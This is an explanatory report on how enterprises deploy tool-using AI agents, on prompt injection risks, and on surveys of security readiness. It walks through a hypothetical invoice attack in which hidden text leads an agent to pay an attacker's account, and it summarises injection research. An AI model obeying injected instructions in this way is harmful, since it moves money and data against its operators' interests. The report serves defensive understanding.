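# Enterprise AI agents: how deployment has outpaced security practice, and how to assess a deployment

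## What a tool-using agent is and how prompt injection works

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can take actions as well as write text. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, document stores, databases and payment systems for tasks such as answering customers, reviewing contracts or paying bills. People outside the company write much of the text these agents process, including emails, invoices and web pages.

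Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. With a chatbot, the result may be only an offensive or false answer. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that in a connected agent, the same manipulation can become a command to read, write, send or execute something.

### The agent loop

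Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Agents for office work go through the same steps:

1. Software assembles a prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model continues the prompt. It works on tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts all text, and produces further tokens one after another. These make up either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to open an attachment.
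3. If the output is a tool call, a conventional program carries it out.
4. That program appends the result to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Many go through connectors, the software that links an agent to a company's systems, often using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

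The model produces only text. A program then acts on that text, such as by opening a file or moving money, which leaves room for a check between the two. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, represents this check as a gate that allows each proposed tool call, blocks it or sends it for review.

A single prompt holds everything the agent has read so far, along with the developer's instructions and the user's request. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, which Bolin explains as a way to save computation. As a result, a sentence from a document the agent opened at the second step is still in the model's input at the twentieth, unless the software has shortened the history in between. Codex labels each item in the initial prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should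 carry.

### An accounts-payable agent at work

A hypothetical company that makes kitchen equipment uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent has tools to read the accounts mailbox, extract the text of a PDF, look up a supplier's record, prepare a payment and send a reply. Its instructions are to match each invoice to an order, pay what the order allows and confirm by email. The payments it prepares go out in the evening bank run.

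A packaging firm emails its monthly invoice for £4,180. The model requests the email and then the attachment, whose text enters the prompt. It requests the supplier's record, and the database returns a standing monthly order for £4,180 and the firm's bank account number. The model then requests a payment, filling in the firm's name, the amount and the account number from the record. Software queues the payment. The model makes one more tool call to send the firm a confirmation, and the run ends.

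The next month, somebody who knows about the standing order sends an invoice in the supplier's name a few days before the real one is due. It looks like the others on screen, but below the total, in type too faint for a person to notice, is a passage written as a note from the company's own finance department. It gives a different bank account for the supplier. The extraction tool returns the faint text along with the rest. The model looks up the supplier's record as before, then requests a payment to the attacker's account, with the correct amount and supplier name. The software executes the request because it is well formed and the agent has permission to prepare payments. The log of this run differs from the previous month's only in the bank account field.

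The attacker sent an email, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Fraudsters have long sent companies false invoices, but those had to get past a clerk, and no clerk sees the passage that instructs the model here. The attack would not succeed every time, because the result depends on the model and the wording. It required an outsider's text to reach the model and a payment tool that accepts whatever account number the model supplies.

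The agent needs the amount and invoice number to make a payment, so the company cannot solve the problem by having it ignore what invoices contain. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority: a web page's author has authority over the page's content, and a tool's provider has authority over the data it returns, but neither has authority over the user's task. Similarly, a supplier may state what it is owed but has no authority to give orders on behalf of the finance department.

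### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The faint passage in the invoice is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker put it in material the agent would later retrieve, without using the agent directly. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the ordinary interface. For example, an employee might persuade the accounts-payable agent to ignore its payment rules.

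Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most work on prompt injection assumed that the user was the attacker. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. In one demonstration, the chatbot could process the open web page through a browser sidebar, and it received instructions from the page that the person viewing it could not see. They compared retrieving untrusted text to executing arbitrary code, and foresaw email assistants that would pass an injection from one mailbox to the next.

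Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained about this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert the safety filters that developers build into a model. Prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, according to the definition reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Natanzi and Tang make a similar distinction, but say that a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection.

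The distinction matters for the accounts-payable agent. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material, but that training offers little protection against a request to pay £4,180 to a packaging firm, because the request involves no such material and making payments is the agent's job.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can change what the command does by typing SQL instead of a name. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input only as a value. The accounts-payable agent's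 lookup tool can work this way, so a supplier name full of SQL commands would match no supplier.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query. He says that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine already treats instructions and data differently. It carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the developer's instructions and the invoice as one sequence and predicts a likely continuation of the whole, so there is no separate place to put the invoice.

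In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a request for approval in their CV. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010. By then many websites used databases but few of them had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to establish safer defaults.

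Role labels in a prompt mark where each part came from, but a model can still register tool output as user text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. The researchers then took messages written by real users and labelled them as tool output, as an injected command would be. Across four models, the classifiers still identified the text as a user's with a probability of 76 to 88%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

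David C's claim that a model makes no distinction is therefore a little too strong. Labels have some effect, but wording has a larger one, and the attacker chooses the wording. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the argument a mathematical form. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to say whether it came from the trusted instructions or from an outsider. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate the observer can reach is

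½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two families of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Words such as "you", "should" and "write" occur in instructions and invoices alike, and at the model's input each has the same representation wherever it came from. TV therefore stays below 1, and the error above zero. Even a distance of 0.98 would leave one item in a hundred on the wrong side.

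Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap exists deeper in the model, where context alters the representation of each word. Measurements by Ye and colleagues support this assumption. Pant and colleagues use it and two further steps to derive that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that untrusted text will never improperly influence a decision to call a tool. The theorem does not show how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to systems in which a separate program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

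Unlike databases, agents sometimes should follow instructions they come across while doing a task. For example, a supplier may ask for the payment confirmation to go to a second address, and the company would want the agent to send it there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, concludes that separating instructions from data would not be enough. A deterministic mechanism would still have to decide when it is safe to act on a new instruction.

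### The confused deputy

David C proposes an older idea as a better guide than SQL. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

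Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it to write in that directory, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. He favoured using capabilities, which combine a reference to a file with permission to use it. A user can then pass the compiler only files that the user already has the right to write to.

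The accounts-payable agent has the same problem as the compiler. The company gave it the authority to pay, but in the redirected run the attacker supplied the account number. Programmers could fix the compiler by finding the places where it opened a file and making it state on whose behalf it was doing so. Programmers can't fix a model this way, because it generates each tool call from the whole prompt, with no reliable record of which sentence caused the call.

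David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to reduce the likelihood of a successful prompt injection and the damage it can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he writes, the system may be a poor use for a language model. He is wary of products that block known bad phrases, and favours limiting an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

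### Where a company can intervene

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens the attack to phishing and lists several defences. Most fall into three kinds, each acting at a different point in the loop.

A filter checks incoming text and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile before the model processes it. In the example, it would sit between the PDF and the prompt and would have to recognise the faint passage as an attack.

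Training a model to ignore commands that arrive in documents has had some effect. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injected commands in a web page, all but one of the models they tested complied in at most 2% of attempts. But a stronger attack by the same team succeeded 56 to 70% of the time.

Filtering and training mainly target instructions that appear where they shouldn't, but an attacker may not need to inject instructions at all. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised false data as trusted data, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent then continued its proper task using the false data. Defences that kept the success rate of injected instructions below 1% let through up to half of these attempts.

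Limits on actions apply after the model has produced its tool call, and do not depend on anyone recognising the attack. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's payment tool took the account number from the supplier's record and gave the model no field for entering one. The faint passage would still reach the model and might influence it, but the £4,180 would go to the packaging firm.

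## How tool-using and document-reading systems are spreading in companies

The kitchen-equipment company in the example deliberately chose an agent to automate its invoices and gave it a payment tool. Often, though, a supplier adds an agent to software a company already uses, or an employee installs one to get through a backlog. How an agent is introduced affects what it can access and whether anyone responsible for security looks at it first.

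### Six routes into a company

Office suites now come with assistants, such as Google's Gemini, that work with the mail, calendar and files an employee can open. A chatbot connected to the same accounts does much the same. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT helps a user prepare for a meeting by checking a calendar, finding Slack messages and emails, and reading documents in Google Drive. Depending on its tools, an assistant may also send messages or change who can open a file. An administrator usually switches the assistant on for the whole company. If it is a new feature under an existing contract, there may be no purchase to prompt a security review.

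Coding agents read source code, documentation and error messages, edit files, and run commands on a developer's computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used agents and found that three of the command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits. Developers can turn some of these confirmations off. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, mentions a mode of Anthropic's Claude Code that skips them. Developers can often install such an agent on their own and attach a connector with one command, so a review happens only if company policy requires it and the developer complies.

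A browser agent reads whatever web page is open and can click and type in it, including in company systems the employee is logged in to. An employee can install one like any other browser unless the IT department blocks it. Of the five browser agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, most stop for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments, and two give the user no way to step in during a task. These agents also read public web pages, where anyone can post text, and two of the five had documented prompt injection vulnerabilities.

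Customer-service agents read messages from the public alongside the company's customer records. They send replies, update records and, in some companies, issue refunds. A department usually buys one as a project with a contract and a budget, so a security review is more likely than for an agent in an employee's browser. The review is also more important because strangers send the agent messages all day.

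Companies also build their own agents on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow. On 8 of the 13 enterprise platforms in the Index, an employee can assemble an agent on a visual canvas. The employee picks connectors that determine what the agent can read and do, commonly ones that read and update customer records. The company may have reviewed the platform when it bought it, but that review can't have covered the agents built afterwards, because each has its own combination of data and actions.

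The last route is staff adopting tools without approval. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a report for which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of those organisations still reviewed work that takes days using processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. The chief information officer of Boston University estimated that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, "some of it going rogue".

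Those are impressions from interviews, and they concern AI in general more than agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Census Bureau researchers, found signs of the same pattern in a far larger sample. The paper reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms around the end of 2025, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. A company's list of approved systems can therefore miss much of what its staff use, though the gap doesn't measure forbidden use, because a manager may know about a tool and accept it.

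Even an approved agent may be reviewed late. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) says that questions about AI tend to go to data science teams, and that security teams often hear of an agent only once it is live. It also describes developers giving integrations far more access than the task needs, because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. This is an opinion piece without data, but it is consistent with the AWS interview findings on slow reviews.

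### What each connector adds

In MCP, a connector is called a "server". The agent's software gets a list of the connector's tools and adds their names and descriptions to the prompt. It then sends each tool call to the connector as a request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a search tool and the words to look up. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's blog, announced a version of the standard in July in which each request also carries the tool's name in a label outside the message. A company's network software can use this label to allow or refuse a call without opening the message.

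Some of these tools only read data, but others can do lasting damage. For example, the database company Supabase told the project that it wanted its connector to ask the user before running a query that would delete data.

Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes three things a connector can supply. Tools are actions, resources are material the model can read, and skills are written guidance on how to do longer pieces of work. Claude began accepting skills from connectors in a public beta in November 2026. These skills are on by default for individual subscribers, but an administrator has to enable them on Team plans.

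All three put text in front of the model. The text that tools and resources return may come from anyone who can write to the connected system, such as a customer who opens a support ticket. Skills come from the connector's publisher, and the model is supposed to follow them, which complicates the earlier point that a tool's provider has no authority over the user's task. Skills also update along with the connector, so users have nothing to install, but the guidance an agent follows can change after the company has approved the connector.

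The risks of connectors multiply because text from one system can trigger an action in another. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads a mailbox that outsiders can write to, and can make payments and send replies. An attacker has two combinations of text source and action to try. The company then connects a document store where suppliers upload contracts, so that the agent can check agreed prices. The connector also includes a file-sharing tool. The agent now reads outsiders' text in two places and can take three actions, which makes six combinations. In one of them, an emailed invoice leads the agent to share another supplier's contract. Nobody planned for that combination, and a review that considered the mailbox and the document store separately would probably miss it.

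### How widely companies use MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) gives the project's own latest download figures for its software development kits, the ready-made code for building connectors and the agents that use them. Programmers and their systems downloaded the kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million a month a year earlier. Total downloads have passed 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year.

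Downloads are a poor guide to the number of companies involved. Automated systems fetch the same kit again whenever they rebuild a program, so one busy software team can account for thousands of downloads. Tool calls are closer to actual use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and has an interest in its success, calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level and more than doubled during August. The foundation does not give the January level, so growth was fast but the number of calls is unknown. Among customers of Honeycomb, a company whose software monitors other software, agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries run each month.

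Stein studied what the connectors do, using 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026. Stein classed a tool as an "action" tool if it directly changes something, rather than reading or analysing data, and estimated use from downloads. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

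These shares reflect programming more than office work, since software tools made up 90% of the downloads and office and administrative tools about 1%. Stein could match only about a fifth of the connectors to download records, and those records leave out connectors that people add inside a chatbot. Stein also warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run routinely. Still, the trend towards action tools is large, and it probably extends to office agents, since companies buy them to get work done.

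Many connectors don't come from the company whose system they open. Those that Stein could identify as official, such as PayPal's and GitHub's, accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads, and the remaining 42% went to connectors from other publishers. Someone published an unofficial connector for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made one and eight months before OpenAI did. An employee who wants a connection doesn't have to wait for the supplier or the IT department. Stein also found signs that AI helped write 62% of new connectors in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

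### Using AI, trying an agent and running one

Adoption surveys measure different things under similar labels. A business counts as "using AI" if its marketing staff draft text with a chatbot. It is piloting an agent if a team is testing one on a limited scale, and it has an agent in production once the agent does regular work on live systems. Production use matters most for security, but figures for it are the hardest to find.

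Of the organizations that publish figures on AI adoption, statistical offices have the least to gain from a high one. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest results of the Census Bureau's business survey, and *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (The Brussels Times) reports those of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. For agents in particular, the academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build them. The table also includes two commercial surveys, one by the consultancy McKinsey and one that AWS commissioned.

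| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026, in Lichtenberg | US businesses | Uses AI in any business function | 25.0% |
| Eurostat, 2025, in The Brussels Times | EU businesses with 10 or more employees | Uses an AI technology | 20% |
| Survey for AWS, in Markovic | European businesses | Uses AI | More than half |
| McKinsey, mid-2025, in Staufer and colleagues | 1,993 companies | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
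| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 306 people building agents | Has an agent in pilot or production | 86 people (28%) |

The American figure has risen quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at between 17 and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. These results can't be compared with those from earlier years, because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 117,000 businesses answered the bureau's supplementary survey on AI that winter, but they were only around 10% of those approached, and keen users of AI may have been more or less likely to reply.

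Large companies are much more likely than average to use AI. The 18% that Bonney and colleagues found rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, and rates reach 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three business functions or fewer.

Reading documents is already an ordinary use of AI in companies. In the EU, the most common application was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses. In the American survey, Bonney and colleagues found that 47% of firms whose workers used generative AI reported document analysis. Most of this is presumably a person giving a document to a chatbot and reading the answer, where the chatbot has no tools that an attacker could misuse through instructions in the document.

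The survey for AWS found a European adoption rate more than twice Eurostat's. Differences in samples and questions may explain part of the gap, but AWS sells AI services and so has an interest in high adoption figures. Eurostat's figure is therefore the safer base rate.

McKinsey's 62% is about agents, but "at least experimenting" includes companies where one team tried an agent and gave up. Staufer and colleagues, who quote the figure, caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Pan and colleagues found their respondents through events and online networks for people who build agents, where deployment should be unusually common. Even there, only 86 of 306 said explicitly that their system was in pilot or production, which the study counts together. Every question was optional, so some may have skipped that one. The study was designed to show how working agents are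 built, and Pan and colleagues say its percentages do not estimate how common each practice is.

None of these sources gives the share of companies with an agent in production. The Census figure suggests an upper limit, because any business that runs an agent is using AI. If respondents answered accurately, no more than about a quarter of US businesses have an agent in production, and the true share is probably well below that. The limit is much higher for very large firms in finance or information, which hold a great deal of other people's money and data.

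Businesses used to overestimate how much their use of AI would grow, but they now underestimate it. TechInformed describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, their forecasts were nearly right, with just over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% doing so. Lichtenberg reports that the latest figure is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier. A security team that plans around its own company's forecast may therefore have less time to prepare than it expects.

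### How autonomy grows after purchase

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user directs the work at level 1, is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, and only observes at level 5. The researchers place the design of enterprise agents at levels 1 to 2 and the deployed agents at levels 3 to 5. During design, an employee chooses the agent's triggers, actions and limits, often with some help from AI. After deployment, an incoming email or a database change can start the agent, and on six of the platforms, including Copilot Studio and Gemini Enterprise, it can then finish the task with no human involvement.

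The two ratings describe different activities, so they don't show that any particular agent gained autonomy over time. They do suggest a problem with approving an agent based on a demonstration. People trying out an agent can watch every run, whereas the deployed agent may run at night on an email that nobody has opened. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

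The Index describes what platforms allowed at the end of 2025. It is based on public documents, not tests of the agents, and rates the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. Many companies are more careful in practice. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. About half mainly served the company's own employees, and teams told the researchers that they started with internal use because mistakes there did less damage and more people were around to catch them.

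These precautions help with reliability more than with prompt injection. Restricting an agent to employees keeps out hostile users, but the accounts-payable agent, which has only internal users, still reads whatever suppliers send. Ten steps are also enough for an attack. In the redirected run, the agent requested the payment to the attacker in its fourth tool call.

Companies also give agents more autonomy on purpose. The AWS report advises them to start with human approval and to widen an agent's freedom once it has proved reliable, like "probation for a new hire". This is a sensible way to find ordinary errors, and the report recommends keeping the option to narrow the agent's freedom again. But suppose the accounts-payable agent began by preparing payments for a clerk to release, and after three months without a mistake the company let it release anything under £5,000 by itself. If no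 hostile invoice arrived in those three months, the company has learned how the agent handles invoices from honest suppliers, but not how it would handle a hostile one. The agent could now pay the false invoice for £4,180 without a clerk's approval.

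## How far security practice lags behind deployment

Most of the evidence on how well companies secure their agents comes from surveys of security and IT staff. The surveys published in 2026 all found that many companies lack basic controls, but their estimates of how many vary widely.

### What the main surveys found

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has the most encouraging result. In a survey that ended in October 2025, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% is made up of 40% whose organisations review the tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assess them only once. Periodic review suits agents better, because a connector can change after the company has approved it. But the survey asked about AI tools in general, so a company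 that assesses its chatbot but not its agents could also answer yes.

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* found worse results. The research company Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026 with support from Check Point, which sells firewalls and other security products. Of the respondents, 64% had agents in pilot or production; the match with the Forum's figure is a coincidence. When asked "Can your current security architecture support AI-driven workloads without significant redesign?", 26% said it was ready or needed only minor adaptations. That question covers all of a company's security systems, so a company could answer no even if it had restricted its one agent well.

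In Check Point's survey, 56% of respondents either had no formal process for testing the security of generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc. 46% had no structured way to assess AI suppliers, and only 20% said their application security controls protected agents.

Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders about AI agents for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the access their task required, known as least privilege. Nearly half (47%) had no reliable inventory of their agents. About a third checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted, and a similar share could detect and contain an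 out-of-scope action within minutes. More than half needed hours and manual work. If the accounts-payable agent queued a false payment in the afternoon, that response might be too slow to stop the payment going to the bank that evening.

AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, surveyed 750 IT leaders in finance, healthcare and government. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy that summarised the results, 88.4% reported at least one agent-related security breach in the previous 12 months. About half of those affected said that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated an agent, which is the closest of these results to a count of prompt injections. The survey also found that 21.1% couldn't tell whether employees were using unapproved tools to build or run agents.

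The UK government, which has no security product to sell, found the lowest share of organisations with controls. Its science ministry, DSIT, published the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* in April 2026, based on fieldwork between August and December 2025. According to Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had security practices or processes to manage its risks. The World Economic Forum's figure from the same period is more than twice as high. One likely reason is that 316 of the Forum's respondents were chief information security officers, a post that few small businesses have. Another is that businesses still considering AI have had less reason to set up controls.

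### Why there is no single gap figure

Suppose the kitchen-equipment company has 400 employees and assessed its invoice agent once, before buying it. In the Forum's survey, it would count among the 64%. In Check Point's, it would count as having an agent in production, and probably as unready, because the mailbox and the payment system have separate security controls. EMA's survey would exclude it because, according to TechInformed, it covered only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agentic AI.

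The company's answer would also depend on what counts as an agent. Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), a survey for the software company OpenText, defines agentic AI as AI that can make decisions, take actions and "learn on its own". The accounts-payable agent doesn't learn from one invoice to the next, so a careful respondent would say the company has no agentic AI. In that survey, 38% had fully or partially adopted agentic AI and 19% had no plans to. In an earlier EMA study of organisations with 500 or more employees, 2% had no plans or interest, according to BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness*. Check Point describes its own 64% in one place as companies with agents in pilot or production, and in another as companies with agents deployed inside live systems, although a pilot may use only test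 data.

Definitions of an incident differ even more. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* (2026) covers 107 companies with more than 100 employees. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported, is at the other extreme.

| Survey | Sponsor | What counts as an incident | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|
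| VentureBeat | VentureBeat's own survey | A confirmed agent security incident or a near miss | 54% |
| Check Point | Check Point | A confirmed security incident related to AI of any kind | 54% |
| EMA, in Mascellino | Cequence Security | An agent acting outside its intended scope, near misses included | 65% |
| AvePoint, in Enterprise DNA | AvePoint | An agent-related security breach in the past 12 months | 88.4% |
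| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

The two figures of 54% measure largely different things. In Check Point's survey, the most common type of incident was the discovery that staff were using unapproved AI, followed by attacks that used AI-generated content, such as phishing emails. Both can happen at a company that has no agents. Half of those with a confirmed incident described their worst one as minor, and only 8% of all respondents reported a severe incident. The press announcement, *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises* (2026), gives a total of 78% by adding the 24% who only suspected an incident to the 54% who confirmed one.

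EMA's 65% also includes near misses. It combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact with the 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. If a clerk noticed the changed bank account and stopped the £4,180 payment, the company would still be counted in the 36%, even though its controls had worked.

The highest figures are hard to believe as counts of security breaches. Only 69% of large UK businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind, including phishing, in the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. That figure is probably too low because, as NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* points out, it includes only incidents that organisations noticed and were willing to report. Even so, it would be strange if breaches through agents alone were more common than attacks of every kind. AvePoint's 88.4% is also well above the share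 of companies in the Check Point and Ponemon surveys that have agents at all. Either AvePoint surveyed unusually keen adopters, or its respondents used "breach" to mean any unwelcome behaviour.

### Why subtracting percentages does not measure the gap

Check Point's main finding is a 51-point gap between the 77% of respondents who had changed their security strategy in response to AI and the 26% who had an architecture that was ready or nearly ready.

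Because the same people answered both questions, we can infer that at least 51% of companies changed their strategy without having a ready architecture. The share would be 51% if every company with a ready architecture had also changed its strategy. If the two groups overlapped less, it would be higher, up to 74%.

Among Check Point's respondents, 64% are running or piloting agents and 26% have a ready architecture. By the same reasoning, between 38% and 64% have agents without a ready architecture. Cybersecurity Insiders could calculate the exact share from the individual responses, but the published results don't include it.

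EMA's survey gives a more useful minimum. If 94% are at least somewhat confident that their agents have no excess access and 32.7% provide least-privilege access, at least 61% have that confidence without taking the step that would justify it. Some of them may keep access narrow through regular reviews. Cequence Security says in its announcement that the other two-thirds use broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never. The announcement also shortens "at least somewhat confident" to "confident", which exaggerates the contrast between respondents' confidence and their practice.

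Percentages from two surveys can't be reliably combined, because different people answered, nobody knows how the groups overlap, and the percentages may be shares of different things. In Ponemon's survey, 38% of organisations had adopted agentic AI. In EMA's, 33% of companies already deploying or evaluating agents provided least privilege. The 5-point difference doesn't show that nearly every company with an agent has restricted it, because the two percentages have different bases. If both samples represented the same kind of company, multiplying 38% by the 67% without least privilege would give about 25% of all organisations. But the samples differ in company size and in their definition of an agent, so that figure isn't reliable either.

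### How much sampling error there is

A survey of a few hundred companies would give a somewhat different answer each time, even with perfect questions. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share that gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For VentureBeat's 54% of 107 companies, it is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 107), or about 9.4 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from about 45 to 63%, so the survey can't establish that a majority of companies have had an incident or near miss. For Check Point's 64% of 1,042 respondents, the margin is about 2.9 points.

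These margins apply only to random samples, which these aren't. Cybersecurity Insiders recruited the respondents to Check Point's survey from its own community of more than 600,000 security professionals. It balanced the sample by role and segment, but that doesn't correct for people being more willing to answer a survey about AI security if they are having trouble with AI. The methodology note still reports a margin of 3.0 points, which is what the formula gives when 1,042 respondents split evenly on a question.

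The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has called a margin of sampling error on an opt-in sample "misleading" (quoted in Langer, 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*). Its later, less strict guidance allows a pollster to report the precision of a non-random sample if the pollster describes the statistical model behind the figure and how it checked the model's assumptions (AAPOR, 2016). Check Point's note does not describe such a model.

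Ponemon started with a list of 56,779 practitioners, which is better practice, but only 1,878 of them (3.3%) returned a usable questionnaire. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, argue that pollsters should report a total margin of error that covers non-response as well as sampling. Half of Ponemon's respondents, for example, said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to AI threats. If everyone who didn't respond would have said no, the share across the whole list would be under 2%, and if they would all have said yes, it would be over 98%. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't respond, and Ponemon warns that their beliefs may be substantially different.

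### Managers and staff give different answers

The answers behind that 50% also varied widely by seniority. Of the respondents Ponemon calls "C-level", 65% said their organisation had tools or processes to investigate and respond to such threats, compared with 35% of those it calls staff and technicians.

The labels are misleading because "C-level" normally means chief executives and their immediate colleagues, but Ponemon applies it to everyone from supervisor upwards, who make up 56% of the sample. Only 6% of the sample are executives or vice-presidents. Just half of the other group are staff and technicians, and the rest include administrators and consultants. The comparison is therefore between managers and everyone else. *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, an article in the security association ASIS's magazine *Security Management*, describes the two groups as working "in the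 same organization". Ponemon's published method doesn't match respondents by organization, so part of the difference could come from the two groups working at different companies.

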